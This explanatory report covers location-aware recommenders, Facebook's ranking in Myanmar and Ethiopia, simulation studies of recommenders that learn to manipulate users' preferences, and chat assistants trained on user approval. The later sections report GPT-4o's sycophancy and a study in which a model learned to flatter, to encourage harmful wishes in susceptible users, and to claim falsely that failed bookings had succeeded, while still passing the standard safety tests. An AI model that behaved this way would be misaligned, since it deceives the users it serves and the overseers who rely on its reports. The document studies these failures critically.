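Suppose Maria clicks on a museum that Amap suggests on Saturday and ignores a shopping centre it suggests on Sunday. Both places started with a probability of 10%. If the museum's probability drops to 5%, the last term in its loss adds 0.21 and training pushes the probability back up. If the shopping centre's probability drops to 5%, training doesn't push it back up, and if it rises to 20%, training pushes it down gently. When *r* and *z* are close to zero, the push to restore a clicked place is 13 times as strong as the push against an ignored one.

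A drawback is that the loss treats the thirtieth missed click like the first. One missed click is weak evidence of what Maria wants, but if she has ignored the shopping centre every day for a month, she probably doesn't want to go. Even then, this stage of training would never push the shopping centre's probability below its original value because of those missed clicks.

Amap ran a live test for a month, comparing its existing system with Gwhere and with a version that skipped this last stage.

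| Change from the existing system | Without the last stage | Full Gwhere |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per page view | +4.23% | +5.83% |
| Share of users who clicked | +4.59% | +6.20% |
| Retention | +1.65% | +2.60% |
| Active users | +5.99% | +9.67% |
| Negative feedback | −5.85% | −11.11% |

Most of the gain in clicks came from the earlier stages, but the last stage accounted for nearly half of the fall in negative feedback. Zhai and colleagues conclude that users were more satisfied. Negative feedback is better evidence of satisfaction than clicks are, because people give it deliberately.

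In offline tests, the version without the last stage ranked the right place first 24.9% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the existing system, but it got more clicks in the live test. Predicting a destination is apparently a different task from getting someone to click on a suggestion. The team does not report how many people travelled to the place they clicked, which a navigation app could also count.

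Information about time and place improves recommendations more for some products than for others. Kim, Agah and colleagues (2025), in *From Time and Place to Preference*, had a language model describe the season, holidays and events at the time and place of each viewing, because in winter people in New York may want different films from people in Florida. On viewing records from Comcast, an American cable company, a recommender using only programme descriptions got its top suggestion right 29.3% more often than a standard model. Adding the language model's notes raised this improvement to 32.8%. On music-listening records, the notes made no meaningful difference. All of these tests were offline.

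### Knowing the moment of need

The rewards used in OneLoc and Gwhere could encourage the systems to exploit people. OneLoc's sales reward, for example, is the same whether people buy because they are hungry or because they find it hard to resist. Neither the OneLoc paper nor the Gwhere paper documents a case of such exploitation.

Suppose Maria is trying to stop drinking. She used to buy drinks at a bar on her way home, and Kuaishou has a record of those purchases and can tell that she is now 100 metres from the bar. Both facts make a model rewarded for nearby sales more likely to show her the bar's video, without any information about her drinking problem. This would arguably be manipulation, even if the model correctly predicted that she might buy a drink and the sale was counted as a success.

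Gwhere's reward depends on clicks, which creates less incentive to favour expensive or tempting places, but its data is more revealing. A history of journeys can show where people sleep, work, worship and receive medical treatment. Zhai and colleagues say they desensitised the training data, but removing names offers limited protection because few people share both a home and a workplace with anyone else. The data is a privacy risk even if nobody uses it to influence people.

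Denying an app access to location removes useful suggestions along with unwanted ones. Maria might want lunch suggestions but never want the app to mention bars. That is a meta-preference, and a system that learns only from clicks and purchases can't distinguish it from a temporary loss of interest in bars.

### Cities, local papers and small places

Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery, hotels and other services, suggests searches while people type. A user in Beijing who types "pizza" might want Domino's, but that suggestion is useless in a city without a branch. *LocalSUG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists each city's most-clicked searches from the past seven days, updates the lists daily, and puts up to ten of these searches into a language model's prompt. The team chose this over training the model on each city's tastes because a model that memorised a popular chain might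 keep suggesting it after every local branch had closed.

In a month-long test on 10% of traffic, LocalSUG raised the click rate by 0.35% and cut the share of searches that found nothing by 3.98%. The second result clearly benefits users, who presumably never want an empty page. Three people in different cities also rated suggestions without knowing which system had produced them, and judged 97.95% of LocalSUG's to be good, against 96.71% of the old system's. As in OneLoc, the training also serves the business, by giving 50% more weight to searches that led to an order.

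Systems that learn from behaviour have less data on small places, because fewer people there generate it. LocalSUG fills the gaps in a city's list with searches that are popular nationally, so a town with little data gets suggestions that reflect big cities. Even so, the click rate rose by 0.63% in the least developed group of cities and by only 0.01% in the most developed. Chen and colleagues think less developed markets had more to gain from a wider range of suggestions. Small cities may still get worse suggestions than large ones, since they may have started far behind.

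OneLoc's distance reward could cause a different problem in the countryside. If every available shop is beyond the cut-off distance, they all get a distance reward of zero, and predicted sales alone determine which video is chosen. Recommendations in remote areas would then depend more on predicted sales than those in cities do. This follows from the formula, but the OneLoc paper does not break down its results by type of area, so outsiders cannot tell whether it happens.

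Readers of local newspapers want local stories, but they also read national and foreign news, and a model trained on all their reading may undervalue their interest in local stories. *A Hybrid Recommendation Framework for Enhancing User Engagement in Local News* (Pourashraf and Mobasher, 2025) trains separate models for local and non-local articles in each subject, then trains a small neural network to combine their scores.

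They measured how often the article a reader opened next was among the top ten suggestions. On artificial data modelled on a newspaper in Syracuse, New York, the share rose from 21.8% with a single model to 32.2%. On real data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, it rose from 42.0% to 50.8%. Simply averaging the separate models' rankings on the artificial data gave 15.8%, worse than the single model, so most of the gain came from learning how much weight to give each model.

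This is weak evidence about local news, because the method separates articles by subject as well as locality, and the comparison does not show which mattered more. In the Danish data, an article counted as local if a language model judged it to be about Denmark, so a Copenhagen story was local even to a reader at the other end of the country. The researchers also did not test the system on live readers. The system might help a struggling paper keep subscribers, but the study can't show that it would bring more attention to a town council.

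### Facebook in Myanmar

A company can feed coordinates and opening hours into a model fairly easily. Judging whether a post is a joke, a news report or a call to attack someone is much harder, because it requires people or software able to interpret the language and the conflict. Predicting engagement requires much less of this knowledge, because a platform can count shares and comments in any language. A platform can therefore become good at spreading posts in a country long before it becomes good at recognising the dangerous ones.

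Suppose a platform halves the views of every hateful post its software detects. If the software finds 80% of such posts in one language and 20% in another, views of hateful posts fall by 40% in the first and only 10% in the second. These numbers are invented, but Facebook's political classifier had a problem of this kind in the countries at highest risk of violence, though that doesn't show how well Facebook's systems handled any one language.

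In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and expulsion against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled across the border, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook contributed to abuses against Myanmar's Rohingya*. Amnesty International's 2022 investigation, *The Social Atrocity*, describes Facebook in the years before the campaign as an echo chamber of anti-Rohingya content. It concludes that the company's algorithms promoted posts that incited violence and hatred. It also cites a United Nations investigation that called Facebook's role in the violence "significant".

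When Amnesty International released the report, it said that Meta "knew or should have known" what its algorithms were doing and that Meta owed the Rohingya reparations. According to Fortune (2022), Meta had said for years that Facebook was a neutral platform that malicious people misused, and that the company's efforts to remove violent and hateful material had fallen short.

Meta concedes that it failed to remove posts but doesn't answer the charge about ranking. A feed that ranks posts by how likely they are to get a reaction isn't neutral, even if nobody at the company wanted to spread hatred. But the effect of ranking is hard to quantify. Amnesty International examines how the Myanmar military and authorities themselves spread anti-Rohingya content, and many people would have seen some of it even in a chronological feed. To estimate how much the ranking added, researchers would need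 to compare what users saw with what they would have seen without it.

The 2017 violence in Myanmar came before the 2018 change to meaningful social interactions, so that change can't be responsible for it. The relevant question is what effect the engagement signals in the earlier ranking had in Myanmar.

Amnesty International's *Myanmar*, a summary of its own report, describes discrimination against the Rohingya as long-standing and says Facebook's algorithms substantially increased the risk of mass violence. The evidence supports this view of Facebook as one contributor to a danger that already existed. It does not follow that the violence would have been avoided without Facebook.

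### Facebook in Ethiopia

The new ranking was in place when war broke out in Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray in November 2020. Ethiopian media hardly covered the areas affected by the conflict, so people used Facebook to share and receive news about it, according to expert briefings to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions (cited in an opinion article: Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). These users would have had few other ways to check a false accusation.

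Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to set up channels for Ethiopian civil society groups to report dangerous posts quickly. Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who have local expertise. But Ethiopian members of its partner programme complained that Meta was complacent about the posts they reported. One said Facebook staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

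In October 2021 a widely shared Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. Users called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

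Professor Meareg's son, Abrham Meareg, brought a case against Meta in Kenya in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war and that the company failed to remove the posts about Professor Meareg. Tekle says false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

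Meta has mainly argued that a Kenyan court cannot hear the case, saying that it is not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court allowed the case to proceed because contractors in Nairobi had been reviewing Facebook content when the petitioners sued. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya’s High Court on Thursday* points out that the court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

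Gathimba also writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because it did not want to lower its figures for meaningful social interactions. She links to an internal document, but the interpretation is hers. It is consistent with Anna Stepanov's account of her meeting with Zuckerberg. However, Facebook did make at least one change to its ranking in Ethiopia for safety, when it demoted distant reshares.

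The killing and the threatening posts are well documented. The case against the ranking also requires evidence that it spread the posts further than they would have gone anyway, and that the killers acted because of them. Meta should be able to tell from its logs how many people saw the posts through recommendations and how many of those people lived in Bahir Dar, but even complete logs could not establish why the men followed Professor Meareg home.

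## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Kuaishou wants OneRec to optimise users' long-term value, and YouTube has already used a recommender that takes later viewing into account. A system rewarded for what people do in future can increase its reward by changing what they want. Much of the research on this problem uses simulated users, because researchers can measure their tastes directly and let a recommender manipulate them without hurting anyone.

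### Why planning ahead can favour changing people

Suppose a recommender shows Maria one video in each of 20 rounds and earns a point whenever she watches. She watches a cooking video with probability 0.6 and an outrage video, such as an argument in a car park, with probability 0.5. After ten outrage videos she develops a taste for them, and the probability that she watches one rises to 0.9.

| Plan | Expected views, rounds 1–10 | Expected views, rounds 11–20 | Total |
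|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking throughout | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Outrage throughout | 5 | 9 | 14 |

A system that looks one round ahead always shows cooking, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. If it looks 20 rounds ahead, it shows outrage instead, losing one expected view in the first half but gaining three in the second. With these numbers, changing Maria's preferences increases total expected views only if the system plans at least 14 rounds ahead.

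Designers can also make a system give less weight to later rewards by using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. Over 20 rounds, showing outrage earns the higher total after discounting only if the factor is above about 0.9.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the change is bad for Maria. If the second kind of video were jazz, which she has always wanted to like, the numbers would be the same, but the system would help her. The example assumes that ten videos are enough to change her taste and that the system has learned this. A real recommender would have to find the pattern in noisy logs, and Maria might close the app before the tenth video.

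### Short-sighted systems can fail too

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that rewarding a recommender only for the user's next reaction can fail to stop it from learning to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself has caused. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, but also by making its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away the people it finds hard to predict.

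Krueger and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. The one-round system has a hidden incentive to change Maria, because changing her would bring it more views but its training doesn't take those extra views into account.

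The researchers tested whether such incentives stay hidden by having a program play a game against its own previous move. In each round it could cooperate or defect. Defecting earned half a point more in that round, while cooperating raised the next round's reward by one point. A program that always cooperated would average 0 points a round, and one that always defected would average −0.5. The researchers trained the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

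They then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. None was trained to look ahead, but selection favoured programs that had been cooperating because they tended to have higher scores when it took place. Q-learning, a common method that estimates how much reward each action brings, sometimes failed the test even without a population. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

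The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article raised their interest in similar ones, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The readership typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred rounds. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so more accurate recommenders had more influence.

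One remedy was to keep moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that any change it made would benefit another program instead. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a recommender and keep the most profitable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that this could favour manipulative strategies even if each version optimises only short-term measures. For example, OneRec's reward covers only the reaction to each video, but Kuaishou also judges new versions by retention. The pressure towards manipulation is probably much weaker than in the simulations, because Krueger and colleagues saw more failures with larger populations and more frequent selection, and a company usually compares only a few versions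 over weeks.

### Annoying users to win them over later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that plan ahead. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender manipulating people's opinions as part of a plan to increase long-term engagement.

They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A causal diagram of recommendation therefore has to include interests that the system can't observe. Since articles can also change those interests, there is a path from

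recommendation → hidden interests → later clicks → reward

Tampering is "learnable" if a system can raise its reward through this path, even if the system never learns to do so. The system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. Maria's 20-round recommender meets this definition. If outrage videos had no effect on her taste, they would bring 10 expected views against 12 for cooking, and the system would show cooking instead.

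Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated five users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from each of the other two sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this effect on studies that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

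A recommender trained with Q-learning made 30 recommendations to each simulated user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. It then went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. The recommender tampered with every user except the centrist, who presumably had no opposing side to react against.

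A rough calculation shows why this can increase clicks. Always showing the strong-left user left-wing posts would bring 12 expected clicks. If the system instead shows eight left-wing posts, then seven right-wing ones, then fifteen left-wing ones, the first fifteen posts bring only 3.9 expected clicks. The plan still brings more clicks overall if the right-wing posts raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to more than 54%. If they raise it to 75%, the expected total is just over 15.

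The result depends on how the simulated users react. A real left-wing reader might leave if shown a run of right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually. Their simulation therefore shows that tampering is the best strategy under their assumptions, but not that a large commercial system would find it.

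One possible fix is for designers to first build a model of a user's preferences, then reward the recommender for the engagement the model predicts instead of the user's real engagement. The recommender can't gain by changing the user because the model doesn't change. But if someone becomes interested in politics on their own, the system will keep using the old preferences and rarely show them political content.

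### Penalising unwanted shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to allow some change in preferences without rewarding the system for causing it. Their method forecasts how a new recommender would change users' preferences, compares the forecast with changes the designers consider safe, and penalises the difference.

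The forecast comes from a neural network trained on past choices. A platform can observe what it offered people and what they chose, but not their preferences, so the network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A fixed rule then turns that estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers run it on the model in a loop. The recommender offers some items, the model predicts the user's choice, and that choice is added to the history before the next round.

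The researchers tested this on simulated users, training the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the exact rule for how the users' preferences changed. It still did well when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate rule for how users choose. On a real platform, though, nobody would know how inaccurate that rule was.

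The researchers proposed two kinds of "safe shifts". The first kind is no change at all from a user's initial preferences. The second, which they call natural preference shifts, is whatever change would occur if the user received random recommendations. They measure how far a recommender departs from these as

Distance = Σ (value of each chosen item by the user's actual preferences − its value by the safe preferences)

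In training, they add up the value of the chosen items by the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. For Maria, cooking scores 12 on all three, for a total of 36. Outrage scores 14 by her actual preferences but only 10 by her initial ones. If random recommendations had alternated between cooking and outrage, she would have reached her tenth outrage video only at the end, so outrage also scores 10 by her natural preferences. Its total is 34, so the system shows cooking.

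The table gives results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. "Short" systems planned only for the next step, while "long" ones planned further ahead.

| Value of chosen items | Short, no penalty | Long, no penalty | Short, penalty | Long, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By actual preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
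| By natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that had negative value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Its high total is partly expected, because it was trained to raise that total.

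The resulting loss of engagement was 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, and it left engagement below that of the short-sighted system without a penalty. A company would be unlikely to accept such a loss voluntarily.

The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the network's imitation of users. It raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52, while engagement fell by only 14%. But the network's estimate of the total without the penalty was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The estimates correctly showed which system was worse but understated how bad it was. A platform using the method would have only the estimates.

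### From simulated users to real ones

None of these simulations shows that a deployed recommender changes its users to get more engagement later. In each one, the researchers decided how preferences respond to recommendations and chose responses that a system could exploit. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built their simulated readers to change. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the political simulation to operators who deliberately reward a system for shifting users' beliefs. He says his thesis isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

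The simulations show that a recommender can learn to change users' preferences through ordinary training, without anyone intending it. To establish that a deployed system does this, researchers would need evidence that its recommendations change preferences and that it selects them because of that effect.

There is some evidence that recommenders can change their users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences, and an experiment on X published in 2026 found that switching on the ranked feed shifted political opinions. But X's ranking at the time was based on predictions of immediate engagement, so the shift could have been a side effect rather than something the system had learned to cause.

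Evidence for the second part would be much harder to get. Most large recommenders are proprietary, and a company that found manipulation in its own product would have good reason not to publish the finding. As of 2024, most deployed recommenders also optimized for short-term results, which makes elaborate manipulation less likely, though they may still exploit people one step at a time. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think recommenders may have learned to promote posts that are sensational or provoke anger, since platforms have had to demote such posts deliberately. They add that these posts may spread for other reasons, including what people choose to produce.

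A platform could test for planned changes to users' preferences by randomly giving users one of two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they plan. After several months, it would offer both groups the same varied selection of videos. If users of the long-term system had developed preferences that were easier to satisfy than the other group's, that would be good evidence that the system had learned to improve its results by changing people.

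### Four tests for manipulation

Even with this evidence, people could disagree about whether the system had manipulated anyone. Carroll and colleagues (2023) compare definitions of manipulation based on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Maria's 20-round recommender shows how the definitions differ.

The recommender has an incentive to change Maria because doing so increases its expected views by two. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a badly trained system might never act on it, and a system that picked videos at random could show her ten outrage videos by chance. Identifying incentives is still useful because engineers can often remove them before any harm occurs.

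Requiring intent excludes accidental effects. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends something if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. They stress that this neither implies that the system has a mind nor excuses its designers. Some systems, including those trained by Q-learning, store only an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, so researchers couldn't inspect one and find a prediction about Maria's taste. They could instead retrain it in a world where outrage videos didn't change her. If it switched to cooking videos, as Maria's recommender would, its original choice must have depended on the effect on her.

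Covertness depends on what Maria knows. She may know that an algorithm chooses her videos but not that the first ten are there to give her a taste for the rest. Carroll and colleagues argue that if she knew this, it would be persuasion if she agreed and coercion if she didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, reject the requirement that manipulation be covert. They think people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. Their view fits Maria's case better, because if a warning appeared on the screen, she wouldn't be forced to watch the videos, but they might still change her taste.

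Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition of harm under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. If Maria regrets her evenings of car-park arguments, the recommender has probably harmed her. If the videos had been jazz, the recommender would have had the same incentive and plan but done her no harm. Some researchers avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Their definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to improve a student's understanding, even though the program is useful only because it changes the student.

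A regulator might therefore reach different conclusions depending on the test it uses. The incentive test identifies a risk before anyone has used the system, but a regulator can apply the harm test only once there are consequences, and must then judge what is good for people. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition, but they think covertness is probably required and that incentives matter even if they aren't part of the definition.

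### Compared with what?

To measure harm or preference shift, researchers must compare what happened with what would have happened without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues ask in the 2023 paper whether "without the recommender" means random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Earlier rankings affect even the chronological feed on X.

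A person's initial preferences are an easy baseline to understand, but using them makes all learning suspect. If a news reader became interested in a foreign election, that new interest would count as a deviation. A baseline of random recommendations allows for some change, but it depends on what the platform offers. If most of the platform's videos are about outrage, most of a random selection will be too.

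The choice of baseline can reverse the result in Maria's case. Suppose the example lasts 30 rounds instead of 20. The baseline recommender, which alternates between cooking and outrage, would show her a tenth outrage video in round 20, so she would have the new taste for the last ten rounds. Showing her only outrage now scores 23 by her actual preferences, 15 by her initial ones and 19 by her natural ones, or 57 in total. Cooking scores 54. The penalised system would choose outrage because the baseline would also have given her the new taste, though later.

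Natural drift can itself be harmful. Maria, who was trying to stop drinking in the earlier example, might start again without a recommender's influence. If that relapse is the baseline, a system that steered her away from bars would count as causing an unnatural shift.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept this objection. They argue that preferences form partly through interaction with technology, so designers should govern how AI systems influence them rather than treat them as fixed. One of their proposals is to limit how far a system can move people from a baseline, which might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. Where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, they concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate, so someone has to decide which changes are improvements.

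Their proposal measures the gap, in each round, between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. It limits both the gap in any one round and the sum of the gaps. If the baseline for Maria is cooking throughout, the gap is 0 in each of the first ten rounds and 0.4 in each of the next ten, for a total of 4. Any limit on the total below 4 would rule out the outrage plan.

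The formula has weaknesses. The limit on each round controls the distance from the baseline, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran say, so it allows a sudden change if the change is small enough. Using expected preferences can also hide large effects. If a system were equally likely to push an undecided voter to the far left or the far right, the two possibilities would cancel out and the measured gap could be zero. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and have not tested it in an experiment.

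### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin think that no baseline can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some people like the way a recommender changes them. They propose learning users' meta-preferences, including which ways of being changed people accept. For example, someone might be happy to learn about jazz from a course but object to an app that made jazz seem more popular than it is.

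Under this proposal, a recommender would predict how its suggestions were likely to change a user and ask for permission first. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. The system could also show users what it has inferred about them, so they could tell it, for example, that a few 1970s musicals were an exception. Maria's answers would let the system plan 20 rounds of jazz but not 20 rounds of outrage, even though each plan has 14 expected views.

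The system would need to predict how its recommendations affect Maria in order to ask her about those effects, and it could use the same predictions to manipulate her. She would have to trust the company to use them only with her permission. Carroll and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answers into account, but they note that platforms would have a direct conflict of interest over some of the answers.

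A recommender could also change people's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin say these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but admit that a system might shift them and then get genuine permission for changes the person would once have refused. They don't know how difficult this would be. The same problem affects a test in Kanwal and Tran's framework, which checks whether people endorse their history with a system at the end of it. If the outrage videos changed Maria's values along with her viewing, she might look back and approve.

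To make this harder, Kanwal and Tran add other constraints. A system should avoid creating lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, avoid making mistaken beliefs worse, and keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. If Maria came to approve of outrage because she now believed that car parks were full of violent strangers, the system would violate the constraint on mistaken beliefs. But applying these constraints requires measuring people's values and beliefs, which nobody currently knows how to do reliably at scale.

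There is also a reason not to protect people's existing view of themselves too strictly. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that being authentic involves both acting on desires you endorse and understanding who you are. He thinks recommenders usually interfere with the first because they learn from behaviour that is weak evidence of what people endorse.

But he also describes cases in which recommendations helped people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. A system that penalised any departure from her initial preferences might never have shown her these. If it had asked in advance how she wanted her tastes to change, she might not have known.

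People can also misread why a feed shows them certain posts. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts back contact with her relatives. In fact, the system was only responding to her neighbourhood. Brown recommends giving users more control over what they see and explaining why they see it. An explanation would have helped Farah, but it would be harder to produce for a system trained on long-term reward, which might show her a post mainly because of what it would lead her to click on weeks later.

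## Chat assistants tuned on user approval and used to sell

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT acts as a recommender system when someone asks it for a hotel in Lisbon or a film for Friday night, because it selects and ranks a few options. Unlike a feed, which rarely tells people why it chose a video, it gives reasons for nearly everything it suggests. It can also argue for its choice, answer the user's doubts and point out what is wrong with the alternatives.

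Kuaishou would have to infer from old purchases that Maria likes a certain bar, but she may have told ChatGPT that she is trying to stop drinking. An assistant could use this to keep bars out of its suggestions, or to find the argument most likely to persuade her to go to one.

Developers tune assistants partly on user approval, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that ChatGPT users can give a reply. Rating a reply takes more thought than lingering over a video and is closer to a stated preference. But users can rate a reply as soon as they have read it, long before they know whether the advice was good.

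### A ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that about 500 million people a week were then using through ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

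OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as ranking weights shape a feed. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

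Suppose someone shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply gets the higher total, 0.66 to 0.50. If approval makes up half, the flattering reply does, 0.65 to 0.60. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

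OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update.

Those reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, and OpenAI had trained the update to earn thumbs-up, so it would probably do well on that measure even if its advice had got worse.

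OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results were good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and might let volunteers try some updates early.

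In its first announcement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. It did not report results from training the model without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up clicks contributed.

Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the problem goes well beyond flattery, because ratings of single replies can't capture effects that build up over months. One study they cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Denton and colleagues are reviewing other people's findings, and they accept that how developers train assistants is only one cause of such effects.

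### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly training on approval could go, five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Amap later adapted for Gwhere, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

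| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim that it had worked, or to put the user off the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
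| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In these runs, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would appreciate an honest answer. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded good advice, while a susceptible minority rewarded encouragement. Each user's description implied either that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, for the susceptible users, or that they were independent, for the rest.

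Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could pick out these users from other cues.

Training on user ratings can favour harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users rate it highly. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 on average, while susceptible users rate good advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 0.790. Giving harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and good advice to everyone else earns 0.802. Training favours the second policy because the other 98% of ratings stay the same. A developer watching average ratings would see a rise of about 1.5% and might take it for a small improvement.

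Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were little help. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer than it was.

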